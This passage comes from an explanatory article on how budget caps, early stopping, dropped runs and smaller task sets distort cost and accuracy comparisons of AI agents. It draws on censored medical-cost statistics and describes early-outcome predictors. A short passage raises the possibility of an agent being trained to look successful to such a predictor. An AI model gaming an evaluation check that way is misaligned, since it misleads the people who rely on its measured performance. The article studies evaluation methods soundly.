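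The score also depends on how the token budget is divided among runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 41.7% of the questions on average. Splitting the same number of tokens among ten shorter runs, and counting a question as solved if any run succeeded, raised the score to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the improvement was only about 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

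*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) removed a cap more directly. It asked agents to turn what their underlying model can do into something cheaper to run at scale, and compared the result with the model's own performance. A limit of 5 million tokens stopped 21 of the original 60 runs. The agents ended the other 39 voluntarily, so the limit can't explain those runs' shortcomings. When the researchers let agents continue past the limit, while still telling them what it was, some improved substantially, but most results remained below the model's own performance.

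### Why more reasoning effort may not help

HAL's results seem to show the opposite. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They compared no reasoning with high effort for Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7, and low with high effort for o4-mini. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations.

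The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most cases, but the 21 cases include ties. Even if none were ties, 36 coin tosses would give 21 or more heads about one time in five. Most of HAL's results also come from a single pass, often over only a few dozen tasks. The data are evidence against a large and reliable benefit from higher effort, but they don't show that it reduces accuracy.

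"High" was also a modest setting for the Claude models, allowing only 4,096 reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call throughout their experiment and varied only the total budget. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they varied different settings.

Raising a cap leaves a run unchanged up to the point where the old cap would have stopped it, provided that the agent doesn't plan around the limit. Its effect on the score is simply

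gain = share of runs the old cap cut off × share of those that then succeed

Raising effort can change every run from the first step, including runs that would have succeeded anyway. The agent may catch a mistake early, or it may abandon a correct answer. Higher effort also uses up a fixed cap faster. A $2 cap allows 40 steps at 5 cents each, but only 20 if extra reasoning raises the cost to 10 cents per step. An evaluator who raises effort without raising the cap is therefore testing the combined effect of more reasoning and a lower step limit.

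Comparing runs that happened to be long with runs that happened to be short is a different kind of comparison, because nobody controlled what each run spent. The same was true of Bai and colleagues' coding runs. *ProgramBench* (2026), another benchmark where agents rebuild programs, plotted test scores against cost for 1,788 runs. The correlation was 0.21, so cost accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores, and many expensive runs scored near zero.

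An evaluator can't use these comparisons to decide whether to raise a cap. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a cap of $5 per task. It solves 60 of them at $1 each and reaches the cap on the other 40. The evaluator then raises the cap to $10, and the agent solves 10 more at $7 each. Every run that cost $1 succeeded, but only a quarter of the more expensive runs did, so higher spending is associated with failure. Yet raising the cap increased the score from 60% to 70%. It also increased the total bill from $260 to $430, or $17 for each additional solution.

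## How does early stopping distort a cost comparison?

A spending limit lowers an agent's recorded cost as well as its score, and it lowers the cost most for agents whose runs would have gone on longest. Suppose that two agents attempt the same ten tasks:

- Agent A solves six tasks at $2 each. It spends $20 on each of the other four and solves two of them.
- Agent B spends $4 on each of the ten tasks and solves six.

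Without a limit, A costs an average of (6 × $2 + 4 × $20) / 10 = $9.20 per task and solves eight tasks. B costs $4.00 per task and solves six. The choice between them depends on how much the two extra solutions are worth.

Now the evaluator ends every run at $5. If *C* is the full cost of a run and *L* is the cap, the log shows

recorded cost = min(*C*, *L*)

A's four long runs each count as $5, so its average cost falls to $3.20. It solves six tasks. B never reaches the cap. A now looks cheaper than B and equally good, although neither agent has changed. If the evaluator drops A's capped runs from the average because they are incomplete, A's average cost falls to $2.00. If the evaluator also drops them from the score, A gets six out of six.

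Other caps lead to other conclusions, even if the agents work in the same way under each one.

| Cap | A's average cost | A solves | B's average cost | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2.40 | 6 | $3.00 | 0 |
| $5 | $3.20 | 6 | $4.00 | 6 |
| $10 | $5.20 | 6 | $4.00 | 6 |
| None | $9.20 | 8 | $4.00 | 6 |

A looks cheaper at any cap between $2 and $7, and B looks cheaper at any cap above that. At a $3 cap, B appears unable to solve any tasks, because each of its solutions costs $4.

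### What a fixed cap leaves unknown

Statisticians call A's four capped runs right-censored, meaning that the data give only a lower limit for their true values. The usual example is a medical trial. *On the use of survival analysis techniques to estimate medical care costs* (Etzioni, Feuer and colleagues, 1999) explains that when the trial ends, the researchers know only that the surviving patients lived longer than the observation period.

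In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) apply the same idea to agents. They record when each run ended and whether it ended in success or at the cut-off. A cost log also needs to mark how each run ended, because otherwise a run that finished at exactly $5.00 looks the same as one the evaluator stopped there.

No analysis can recover what runs stopped at a fixed cap would have cost. The log would be identical whether A's four long runs would have gone on to cost $5.01 or $500 each. Similarly, *Linear regression analysis of censored medical costs* (Lin, 2000) explains that, without strong assumptions, researchers can't estimate patients' costs over a period longer than they followed any patient.

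They can estimate the average cost up to the cap, which is the area under a curve showing the share of runs that cost more than each amount *c*:

average cost up to *L* = ∫₀ᴸ P(*C* > *c*) d*c*

All of A's runs cost at least $2, and 40% cost more. The area up to $5 is therefore $2 + 0.4 × $3 = $3.20. The cap hides the area between $5 and $20, which is 0.4 × $15 = $6.00, exactly the difference from $9.20. In general,

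hidden cost per run = share of runs capped × average further cost of those runs

The evaluator knows what share of runs hit the cap, but not how much more those runs would have cost without it. Still, the share is enough to calculate how large that extra cost would have to be to change a conclusion.

### Benchmarks that count their capped runs

Pan and colleagues' microscopy benchmark, BIABench, suits this calculation because they report the share of runs that reached the time limit for each combination of scaffold and model. The shares range from 0% to 21%, and Kimi K2.6 has the highest in both scaffolds that ran it.

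In one of these scaffolds, DeepSeek Harness, Kimi K2.6 cost an average of $1.85 per run and Claude Opus 5 cost $4.53. The limit stopped 10 of Kimi's 48 runs. Kimi's average would have matched Opus's if each of those ten runs had cost another $12.86, about seven times Kimi's average for a whole run. That is unlikely, and the limit stopped some Opus runs too, so Opus is almost certainly the more expensive model.

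Kimi cost $2.09 in the other scaffold, Claude Code. The 24-cent gap between the scaffolds would disappear if finishing each stopped run had cost $1.15 more in DeepSeek Harness than in Claude Code. The data therefore don't show which scaffold is cheaper for Kimi.

The time limit was generally four hours, but two hours for most of the runs that tested other models in these scaffolds. This difference may partly explain why some agents reached the limit more often than others. A stopped run could still earn points, because Pan and colleagues scored whatever files it had written. Kimi delivered files in 94% of its DeepSeek Harness runs, so most of the stopped runs must have left something to score.

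Capped runs make up a larger share in *DetourBench* (2026), which counts the accesses interactive agents use and compares them with the minimum possible. Of 375 runs, 95 used up the access budget. These runs account for all but four of the failures, so the number of accesses failed runs would have used without the cap is almost entirely unknown. The benchmark also compares the five models on eight tasks that every model solved in all three attempts, so the cap stopped none of these runs. On one of these tasks, the most efficient model averaged 17.0 accesses and the least efficient 21.7. This comparison is sound, but it leaves out the hard tasks, where access counts may differ most.

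*ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) calculates how much its cap could have affected scores. The cap cut off 48 failing runs in one test condition and 411 in another, where agents scored 12.3 percentage points lower. If all these runs had succeeded with a higher cap, the gap would have shrunk to 0.3 points. If only the 411 had succeeded, by the same arithmetic, that condition would have scored about 1.3 points higher than the other. The cap could therefore explain anywhere from none to all of the gap.

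Such limits are possible for a score because each run either succeeds or fails, but a cost has no maximum, so the same method gives only a lower limit.

### When the capped figure is the right one

A user who would impose the same cap needs the capped figure. If a company stops every run at $5, it will pay $3.20 per task for Agent A and get six solutions. A is a better choice than B for that company, regardless of what A could have done with $20.

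Some benchmarks make the limit part of the task. In *Agent in a Bottle*, an agent has to label millions of items within ten hours and 5 million tokens, and it can check how much of each remains. When either runs out, the evaluators replace any missing labels with uninformative answers. An agent that uses its whole budget on preparation and delivers no labels has failed at what the benchmark measures.

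But the capped figure is right only for that cap, in the same unit and at the same prices. Runs capped at $5 also show what would have happened at $3, provided the agents didn't plan around the limit, but not what would have happened at $10. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends plotting success against deadline. Users can then find the result for their own limit, as long as it is no higher than the evaluator's cap.

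### When the clock stops the run but the result is in dollars

Cut-offs sometimes vary from run to run. For example, an evaluator may start runs at different times and stop them all on Friday evening. Some long runs then finish because they started early enough, so the data contain information about what long runs cost.

The Kaplan–Meier curve is the standard method for estimating survival from incomplete records like these. At each point where a run ends, it calculates the fraction of runs still under observation that continue, then multiplies these fractions together. The method assumes that runs cut off early would have continued like those still under observation.

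Etzioni and colleagues show that this can be true for time without being true for money. In their simulation, half the patients cost $1 a month and half cost $10, and random cut-offs ended observation of some patients early. The curve estimated survival times well but overestimated costs substantially. When the rates were $1 and $2, the cost estimate was only slightly off.

In a small example, half of 80 agent runs cost $1 an hour and the other half cost $10 an hour. In each half, 20 runs need one hour and 20 need three. The full cost of a run is therefore $1, $3, $10 or $30, with 20 runs at each cost, and the mean is $11. The evaluator randomly chooses half of the runs at each cost and stops any of these still going after two hours. This cuts off ten runs at $2 and ten at $20.

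| Method | Estimated mean cost |
|---|---|
| Average all recorded amounts | $9.63 |
| Average only the finished runs | $9.17 |
| Kaplan–Meier curve in dollars | $12.70 |
| Weight finished runs by their chance of being seen | $11.00 |

The ten runs cut off at $2 would have ended at $3. But the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that they would have continued like the 50 runs still under observation above $2, and 40 of those are fast spenders that cost at least $10. The cut-off was random in time, but the amount a run had spent by then depended on how fast it was spending. Applied to hours instead of dollars, the method gives the correct mean of two hours.

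The last row uses an idea from Bang and Tsiatis (2000), in *Estimating medical costs with censored data*, who proposed weighted estimators for this problem. A three-hour run had a one-half chance of escaping the cut-off, so each one that finished counts twice, for itself and for one that didn't:

(20 × $1 + 2 × 10 × $3 + 20 × $10 + 2 × 10 × $30) / 80 = $11.00

For *n* runs, the formula is

mean cost = (1/*n*) × Σ *C*ᵢ / *G*(*T*ᵢ), summed over the finished runs

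where *T*ᵢ is how long run *i* took and *G*(*T*ᵢ) is the chance that a run of that length escapes the cut-off. If the evaluator doesn't know these chances, a Kaplan–Meier curve can estimate them from the data, with time as the scale and being cut off as the event.

In 1997, Lin and colleagues had published a different solution, which splits time into intervals, multiplies the average cost of each interval by the share of runs still going, and adds up the results. In the example, each hour costs an average of $5.50 per run still working. All runs work for the first hour and half work for the second and third, so the average total per run is $5.50 + $2.75 + $2.75 = $11.00.

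This method also uses what the stopped runs spent before the cut-off. It suits agents well because logs of model calls usually include each call's time and cost. According to *Techniques for estimating health care costs with censored data* (2012), it assumes that cut-offs fall on the boundaries between intervals, while Bang and Tsiatis's method allows them at any time.

The errors can be large in real data. *Techniques for estimating health care costs with censored data* uses records of 43,888 heart-failure patients in Ontario, 32% of whom had incomplete follow-up over the 1,080 days studied. Averaging all recorded costs gave $30,420 per patient, 17% less than the weighted estimate of $36,490.

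Dropping incomplete records can also hide a cost difference between groups, which is the greater danger when comparing agents. Lin estimated that over five years, patients whose ovarian cancer had spread to distant organs cost $4,527 more than patients with localized cancer. When he used only the complete records, the difference fell to $736, because dropping the others made the patients whose cancer had spread look cheaper and those with localized cancer look more expensive.

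### When weighting works

Weighting requires that the cut-off not depend on how the run is going, except through information the analysis accounts for. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies a similar condition when evaluating agents' confidence. It accepts runs that reached a step limit fixed in advance, but excludes runs that ended because the software couldn't parse the model's output, since such failures are a sign that the agent was in trouble.

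The weighting also requires every run to have some chance of being observed for long enough. With a fixed cap of $5, the chance of seeing a cost above $5 is zero, so the weight would be one divided by zero.

Lotan and colleagues meet both conditions by design. They decide at random whether to continue a run, with a probability that never falls below a set minimum. An evaluator with a $5 cap could do something similar by letting a random quarter of the capped runs finish and counting each of those four times. If Agent A attempted 100 tasks with the same mix of costs, 10 of its 40 long runs would finish, and the estimate would be

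(60 × $2 + 4 × 10 × $20) / 100 = $9.20

In practice, A's long runs wouldn't all cost exactly $20, so the estimate would depend on which ones the evaluator happened to continue. A smaller chance of continuing gives each finished run more weight and makes the estimate less reliable. In the simulations in *Techniques for estimating health care costs with censored data*, the weighted estimate did well with light and moderate censoring but was much too high when 53% of the cases were incomplete. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reports that when very few cases are incomplete, even methods that wrongly assume independent cut-offs cause little bias. Weighting is therefore most useful when a moderate share of the runs is incomplete.

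### Equal caps can be different tests

Even when every agent has the same cap, the result depends on the cap's unit. Suppose two agents can both solve a task without a cap. Agent X uses a fast model with cheap tokens and takes many steps. Agent Y uses an expensive model that takes a long time to reason before each step.

| | X needs | Y needs | Cap | Who finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $1.50 | $4.00 | $2 | X |
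| Tokens | 3.7 million | 0.7 million | 2 million | Y |
| Steps | 60 | 25 | 40 | Y |
| Time | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | X |

All four caps are the same for both agents, and each one produces a winner.

*Agent in a Bottle* partly adjusts its token budget for price by counting each output token as two tokens and each cached input token as a tenth of one. Under the same budget of 5 million weighted tokens, Claude Opus 5 still cost an average of $29.02 per run and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite $0.22. Opus 5's output tokens cost five times as much as its uncached input tokens but count only double, so the budget would cost $25 if spent entirely on uncached input and $62.50 if spent entirely on output.

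A price change also alters how much work a dollar cap allows. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna to a fifth of what it had been, a $2 cap allowed five times as many tokens, or about 2.2 times as many steps for an agent that re-sends its history at each step. Luna's score could therefore rise between June and August without any change in the model.

How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on the evaluator's hardware and how busy the provider is. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* argues that nobody can adjust for delays from either source afterward. Some tasks do require speed, however. For example, a computer's startup prompt disappears after a few seconds, and an agent that responds too late fails the task.

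Software doesn't always enforce a cap exactly. In *GateTruth* (2026), which tests agents on chip-design problems, the software checks the budget only between steps, so one long model call or tool call can push spending over the cap. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single call with 272,000 fresh input tokens costs $1.09, so an agent that makes this call just before reaching a $2 cap would spend about $3. Recording that run as $2 understates its cost.

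### The agent that gives up

An agent can also look cheap because it quits some tasks early. Suppose Agent G solves the same six tasks as A for $2 each and abandons the other four after spending 50 cents on each. It solves six tasks and averages $1.40 per task, so it appears better than both A and B at a $5 cap.

G's runs ended on their own, so they aren't censored, and $1.40 is G's actual cost, which needs no statistical correction. But that figure doesn't show what the four hard tasks cost to solve, because G quit them after little work. Quitting early would be a strength if all four were impossible, but A solved two of them for $20 each.

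In *GateTruth*, low resource use accompanied both failure and success. Llama 4 Maverick had a median cost close to zero and met none of the eight objectives in one part of the test. *GateTruth* says this is consistent with the model stopping early. Claude Opus was the only model to meet most of the objectives, and it used the fewest tokens and the least time of the three Anthropic models.

The scores make that case easy to interpret, but it is harder when an agent gives up on only some tasks, because its average cost mixes abandoned runs with full ones. Reporting costs separately for solved and unsolved tasks helps. G and A both spend $2.00 on a solved task, but on an unsolved one G spends $0.50 and A spends $5.00 under the cap. A Pareto frontier can't reveal the problem, because no agent can beat the cheapest one on cost, so even an agent that does nothing and solves nothing would be on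 the frontier.

Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 has the opposite problem, running up high costs on tasks it can't solve. A cap would probably reduce its cost more than GPT-5's, which would hide part of the cost difference that matters to users who don't set a cap.

### Passes stopped partway

When an evaluation stops because the budget for the whole pass has run out, the result depends on the order of the tasks. Suppose 100 tasks run from easy to hard. The first 50 cost $1 each, and the agent solves 40 of them. The last 50 cost $6 each, and it solves 16. A full pass would cost $350, or $3.50 per task, and the agent would score 56%.

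An agent with a $200 budget for 100 tasks might run out of money after 75, having solved 48 and left 25 hard tasks unattempted. If the evaluator counts only the attempted tasks, the agent scores 64% at $2.67 per task, a higher score and a lower cost than it would have had on the full set. If the evaluator marks the other 25 as incorrect, as ARC Prize does on its leaderboard, the score is 48%, and the cost per task is $2.67 if divided by 75 tasks or $2.00 if divided by 100. Another agent with cheaper tokens might finish all 100 tasks, and its average cost would then include the hard tasks that the first agent never reached.

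An evaluator can compare the two agents fairly on the 75 tasks that both attempted, though the result may not hold for the other 25. Shuffling the task list beforehand is better, because the attempted tasks are then close to a random sample. Shuffling doesn't help if the evaluator starts all the tasks at once and stops everything after an hour, because the runs that finish will mostly be the short ones. The evaluator should instead stop launching new tasks and let the current runs finish.

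Readers also need to know when a result comes from an incomplete run. ARC Prize warns that results marked "preview" may be based on incomplete testing, and one score on an earlier version of the benchmark is footnoted as an estimate from partial results.

### Errors left out of the average

Evaluators often exclude runs that crashed, on the grounds that the agent wasn't at fault. This lowers the average cost if long runs crash more often. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of causing a crash. A 10-step run then finishes 90% of the time, but a 100-step run finishes only 37% of the time. If half the tasks take 10 steps and cost 10 cents, and half take 100 steps and cost $5, the true average is $2.55, but the average for runs that finish is $1.51.

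Pan and colleagues kept crashes, timeouts and empty submissions in their results. They retried runs that failed because of infrastructure problems and excluded them if they failed again for the same reason. They also excluded runs that a provider's safety filter blocked. These included all three attempts by Claude Code and Codex at one task, so those agents' scores cover 15 tasks instead of 16. If the blocked runs had counted as zeros, Claude Code's score would have fallen from 0.65 to 0.61, and its lead over DeepSeek Harness would have dropped from 0.07 to 0.03.

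In a separate test with more detailed instructions, the researchers excluded nine runs of one task because DeepSeek Harness sent images that exceeded the provider's size limit. They repeated the task until they had three runs to score. Excluding the failed runs is reasonable for studying how the model responds to instructions, but anyone who used the same scaffold on that task could hit the same error and would pay for the failed attempts.

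### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator can also bias a cost figure by ending a run as soon as the agent succeeds. Lotan and colleagues end each run when an external check confirms that the agent has solved the task, and they count the interactions up to that point. This is a sensible measure of how quickly an agent finds a solution, but users without such a check also pay for what the agent does afterwards. If an agent fixes a bug at step 20 but keeps testing until step 30, it sends about 2.2 times as much input in total as it would have if it had stopped at step 20.

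The same problem arises with whole passes if the evaluator looks at the results before deciding whether to continue. Suppose that two agents are identical and an evaluator hopes to show that one of them is cheaper. After one pass each, the favorite is ahead half the time. If it isn't, the evaluator runs another pass of each agent, compares the new averages, and stops as soon as the favorite is ahead. The chance that this happens within *n* passes is

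1 − (2*n*)! / (*n*! × *n*! × 4ⁿ)

which is 69% for three passes and 75% for five. The formula assumes that the passes are independent and that ties don't occur. Every cost in the report would be accurate, and the evaluator wouldn't have discarded any runs. Fixing the number of passes in advance removes the bias, and the chance returns to 50%.

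## Can evaluators stop runs early to save money without spoiling the result?

The outcome of a run is often clear well before the run ends. In one 45-step coding run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent fixed the bug with a one-line change at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing it. An evaluator who recognized the fix could have stopped there and recorded a success, saving about half the steps and, if each step re-sent the full history, nearly three quarters of the input tokens.

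Shi and colleagues' method, EarlyEval, tries to recognize such moments automatically by learning from other agents' runs on the same benchmark.

### How EarlyEval predicts the score

The evaluator first trains the predictor:

1. Collect finished runs by other agents, along with whether each run succeeded. EarlyEval discards runs of fewer than 10 steps.
2. Cut each run into prefixes (the first step, the first two steps, and so on) and label every prefix with the run's final outcome. Long runs produce more prefixes, so each of their prefixes gets less weight.
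3. Describe each prefix with up to 517 numbers. Some count what the agent has done, such as edits, repeated actions and failed tests. Others summarize the text of the task, the actions and the feedback. If the benchmark has a reference solution, a third group measures how much the agent's work overlaps with it.
4. Train two classifiers on these numbers, one to recognize runs that will succeed and one to recognize runs that will fail.
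5. Calibrate both on runs kept out of the training, so that a confidence of 95% means the prediction is right about 95% of the time.

When evaluators test a new agent, both classifiers check the run after every step. If either one's confidence reaches a set threshold, the run stops and that classifier's prediction becomes the run's score. Otherwise, the run finishes and the benchmark grades it as usual. The classifiers are collections of decision trees that take less than a millisecond per check, so they add almost nothing to the cost.

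Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on 21,678 recorded runs from three benchmarks. They held out one agent at a time, trained the predictor on the others, and worked out where it would have stopped the held-out agent's runs. For Terminal-Bench they did this twice, first excluding all runs that used the held-out agent's model from the training data, then excluding all runs that used its scaffold.

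| Test | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Output tokens saved | Average shift in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 28.7% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 42.7% | 27.9% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 17.4% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 29.4% | 0.9 points |

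On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 35% of the runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.991, and 13 of the 16 agents kept their rank. Solve rates changed little, partly because the errors partly offset each other. EarlyEval wrongly recorded a success in about 1.2% of all runs and a failure in about 0.5%, which raised the overall solve rate by 0.8 points.

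Lowering the threshold saves more steps but shifts solve rates more. At 0.75, EarlyEval would have saved 63% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified, but solve rates would have shifted by an average of 4.1 points. For each test, the researchers recommend the lowest threshold that kept the shift to about two points. They could identify that threshold only because they had the full results, so an evaluator who must choose one beforehand may do somewhat worse.

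The success classifier works well only on SWE-bench Verified. On Toolathlon it never reached the 0.90 threshold, and on Terminal-Bench with an unseen scaffold, only 69% of its predictions were right at a threshold of 0.85. Shi and colleagues therefore used the failure classifier alone to rank agents on these two benchmarks. Its errors all lower the score, so they can't cancel out. In the unseen-model test, agents lost 2.0 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold lost 4.6.

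Neither of these benchmarks releases reference solutions, but that probably isn't why the results are weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the reference features lowered accuracy only from 95.0% to 93.9% and the share of steps saved from 26.0% to 24.7%. Removing the features that describe the agent's behavior reduced the share of steps saved much more, to 16.4%.

EarlyEval also uses other agents' past runs on the same tasks to learn which tasks are hard, so it can't be used on a new benchmark with no past runs. *DynSTEER* (2026), which proposes a competing method, criticizes EarlyEval's classifiers as black boxes that don't explain why a run failed. This matters little for a score, but a developer trying to fix the agent would want the explanation, and would also lack the rest of the log because the run was stopped early.

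### Unfamiliar agents, close rivals and gaming

An average shift of one or two points can hide a large error for a single agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied EarlyEval's design, without reference solutions, to about 500 SWE-bench Verified runs by each of ten models. At a threshold of 0.95, 93% of the 2,822 early predictions were right. But for GPT-5 mini, 51 of the 235 predicted successes were wrong. Those errors alone would raise the model's measured solve rate by about 10 points.

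Cao found no evidence of a broad problem with unseen agents. Large errors persisted across the checks only for predicted successes for GPT-5 mini and predicted failures for Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a new agent will show similar errors, so Cao recommends checking the predictions on each new agent before relying on them.

Predicted successes were less reliable for models with low solve rates, and predicted failures were less reliable for models with high ones. Errors of both kinds make weak agents look better relative to strong ones. Shi and colleagues' SWE-bench results fit this pattern, since the average score rose by 0.8 points while the top three agents each lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

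This is a problem when two agents have similar scores. A high rank correlation across 16 agents mostly reflects pairs that are easy to tell apart, and a one-point shift in score can reverse the order of two agents that are half a point apart.

In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) used completed results to calculate what share of the tasks an evaluator would need to see to tell which of two agents is better. They allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts and 25% undecided comparisons. On three benchmarks, 15% to 25% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and on the related SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons were still undecided after 95% of the tasks. The calculation used only real outcomes, so an evaluator who replaces a third of them with predictions shouldn't expect to separate close rivals on SWE-bench Verified.

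A developer could also train an agent to look successful to the predictor. The closest evidence comes from *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), which used a similar predictor to save computation while training a small model on customer-service tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times. When the predictor's confidence was high enough, the attempt ended early and the prediction became the model's reward.

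| Training method | Computation saved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 20.8% |
| Ordinary training | – | 35.0% |
| Cautious stopping, 4 of 16 attempts always finish | 10% | 35.6% |
| Any attempt can be stopped, threshold 0.8 | 47% | 31.9% |
| Any attempt can be stopped, threshold 0.7 | 63% | 28.3% |

The last two rows use a predictor that had examples of each task from the start. More aggressive stopping saved more, but the model learned less. Ordinary prediction errors would also weaken training, so this doesn't show that the model learned to exploit the predictor. Results also varied by two to four points between repeats. The risk of exploitation is greater for a benchmark than for this experiment, because a developer has a reason to exploit the predictor and EarlyEval's code is public.

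### StopLoss: giving up on runs that will probably fail

Liang and colleagues' StopLoss predicts only failure. It consists of five fine-tuned copies of a small language model, which read the agent's three most recent actions and their results. They first do this at the fifth tool step, then every three steps. Each copy estimates the probability that the run will fail if it continues, and StopLoss ends the run if the average reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that StopLoss would stop at most 5% of a set of successful runs.

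They tested StopLoss on tasks it hadn't seen in training, again by replaying finished runs. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance. Given one moment from a failing run and one from a successful run at a similar level of spending, it scored the failing run higher 56% to 62% of the time. The table shows the results. Costs include the monitor and assume no discount for cached input. Cost per success is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved.

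| Benchmark and agent's model | Successes lost | Failures stopped | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

In the third row, StopLoss stopped more successful runs than failing ones. It lost 28% of the successes, far above the 5% target, and cut the share of tasks solved from 68% to 49%. Liang and colleagues suggest this is partly because successful runs take longer on SWE-bench Pro, so they go through more checks at which they could cross the threshold.

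Cost per success still fell because StopLoss avoided so much spending. If *g* is the share of spending avoided, *m* is the monitor's cost as a share of the original spending, and *r* is the share of successes lost, then

cost per success with stopping / cost per success without = (1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

Stopping lowers the cost per success only if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. In the third row, stopping reduced total spending by about 45%. Spending that money to let every run finish would have produced 40 more solutions at about 1.6 times the average cost of a solution, which many users would gladly pay.

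The formula also explains why using a better predictor can raise costs. Claude Opus 5 was the best judge of Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified and avoided 16% of the spending. But its checks cost 45% of the original spending, so the cost per success rose by 35%.

### The evaluator's bill and the agent's cost

EarlyEval is a shortcut for the evaluator. People who use the agent won't have the predictor, so their runs will continue to the end and cost as much as before. StopLoss, by contrast, can be part of the agent. A company that deploys an agent with StopLoss really does save the money, and really does lose the solutions. The two uses call for different accounting:

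| | Evaluator's shortcut | Part of the deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a stopped run | An estimate of how it would have ended | What the agent had achieved when it stopped |
| Agent's cost for that run | The full cost, which the evaluator must estimate | The amount spent before the stop |
| Cost of the predictor | Belongs to the evaluation | Belongs to the agent |
| Stopping a run that would have succeeded | A measurement error | A real failure |

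An evaluator who stops runs early and reports the resulting bill as the agent's cost will understate that cost. Adding a fixed percentage to every agent's bill won't fix this, because the savings differ between agents. In Shi and colleagues' unseen-scaffold test, the failure classifier saved 1.8% of the steps for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Terminus-2 scaffold and 20.9% for the same model in Claude Code. If both agents needed equally many steps to finish, Claude Code would appear to need 19% fewer because the classifier detected its failures more easily.

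### Letting a random sample finish

The evaluator can estimate the missing cost as with capped runs, by letting a random sample finish even when the predictor signals a stop. Gill and colleagues similarly require 4 of every 16 attempts to finish, which keeps some of the rewards free of prediction error.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks. In 130 runs the predictor never signals a stop, and these cost $3 each. In the other 70, it signals a stop after $2, and finishing would cost another $4. The agent's true average cost is

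(130 × $3 + 70 × $6) / 200 = $4.05

If the evaluator stops all 70, the bill is $530, or $2.65 per task. If a random fifth of them continue, those 14 runs cost another $56. Their extra cost counts five times, so the estimate is

($530 + 5 × $56) / 200 = $4.05

The evaluation now costs $586, still 28% less than the $810 for running everything to the end. In practice, the further cost would vary from run to run. If its standard deviation were $4, the estimate would have a standard error of about 33 cents, much smaller than the $1.40 error from using the billed amount as the estimate.

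The evaluator can use the same sample to correct the score. For each sampled run, the evaluator subtracts the prediction from the actual result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), adds up the differences, multiplies by five, and adds the total to the number of recorded successes. But with 14 runs this correction is very imprecise. If 95% of the predictions are right, the sample will contain zero, one or two errors, and each error changes the solve rate by 2.5 points. A small sample is enough to correct the average cost and reveal a badly miscalibrated predictor, like the one for GPT-5 mini, but not to determine which of two agents with close scores is better. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development and full runs for published scores.

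### Running fewer tasks instead

An evaluator can also save money by running fewer tasks but letting every run finish. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved. Tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to distinguish between agents. The information a task provides about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that solve it, so it is highest when half of them do.

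On seven agent benchmarks, this rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold reduction. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this to 2-fold to 3.5-fold and contrasts it with the 100-fold to 200-fold reductions possible on benchmarks of single questions. These benchmarks often have thousands of questions, many of them redundant, while an agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks.

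The smaller set preserves rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga tested agents in unseen scaffolds, the best selection method for each benchmark ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly but explained only 65% of the variation in full scores. The rule also requires full-benchmark results from five to ten agents, and it fails if few tasks are of medium difficulty. SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, had only four such tasks out of 65.

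Running only the cheapest tasks is a worse idea. Huang and Shen found that the cheapest quarter of the tasks on a customer-service benchmark cost 11.5% as much as the full set. But in four of the five cases where one agent was better by more than five points, the results on the cheap tasks failed to show a lead that large.

A smaller task set can distort the estimate of the agent's cost as well. Ndzomga calculates the dollar savings as if every task cost the same, but the rule drops the hardest tasks, where agents often spend the most. The average cost of the remaining tasks may therefore underestimate the average for the full benchmark.

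Evaluators could both run fewer tasks and stop runs early, and Shi and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Halving the number of tasks and saving 30% on each remaining task would cut the bill by 65%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the tasks that best distinguish between agents are also the ones whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

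## Which cost measure should a benchmark user compare?

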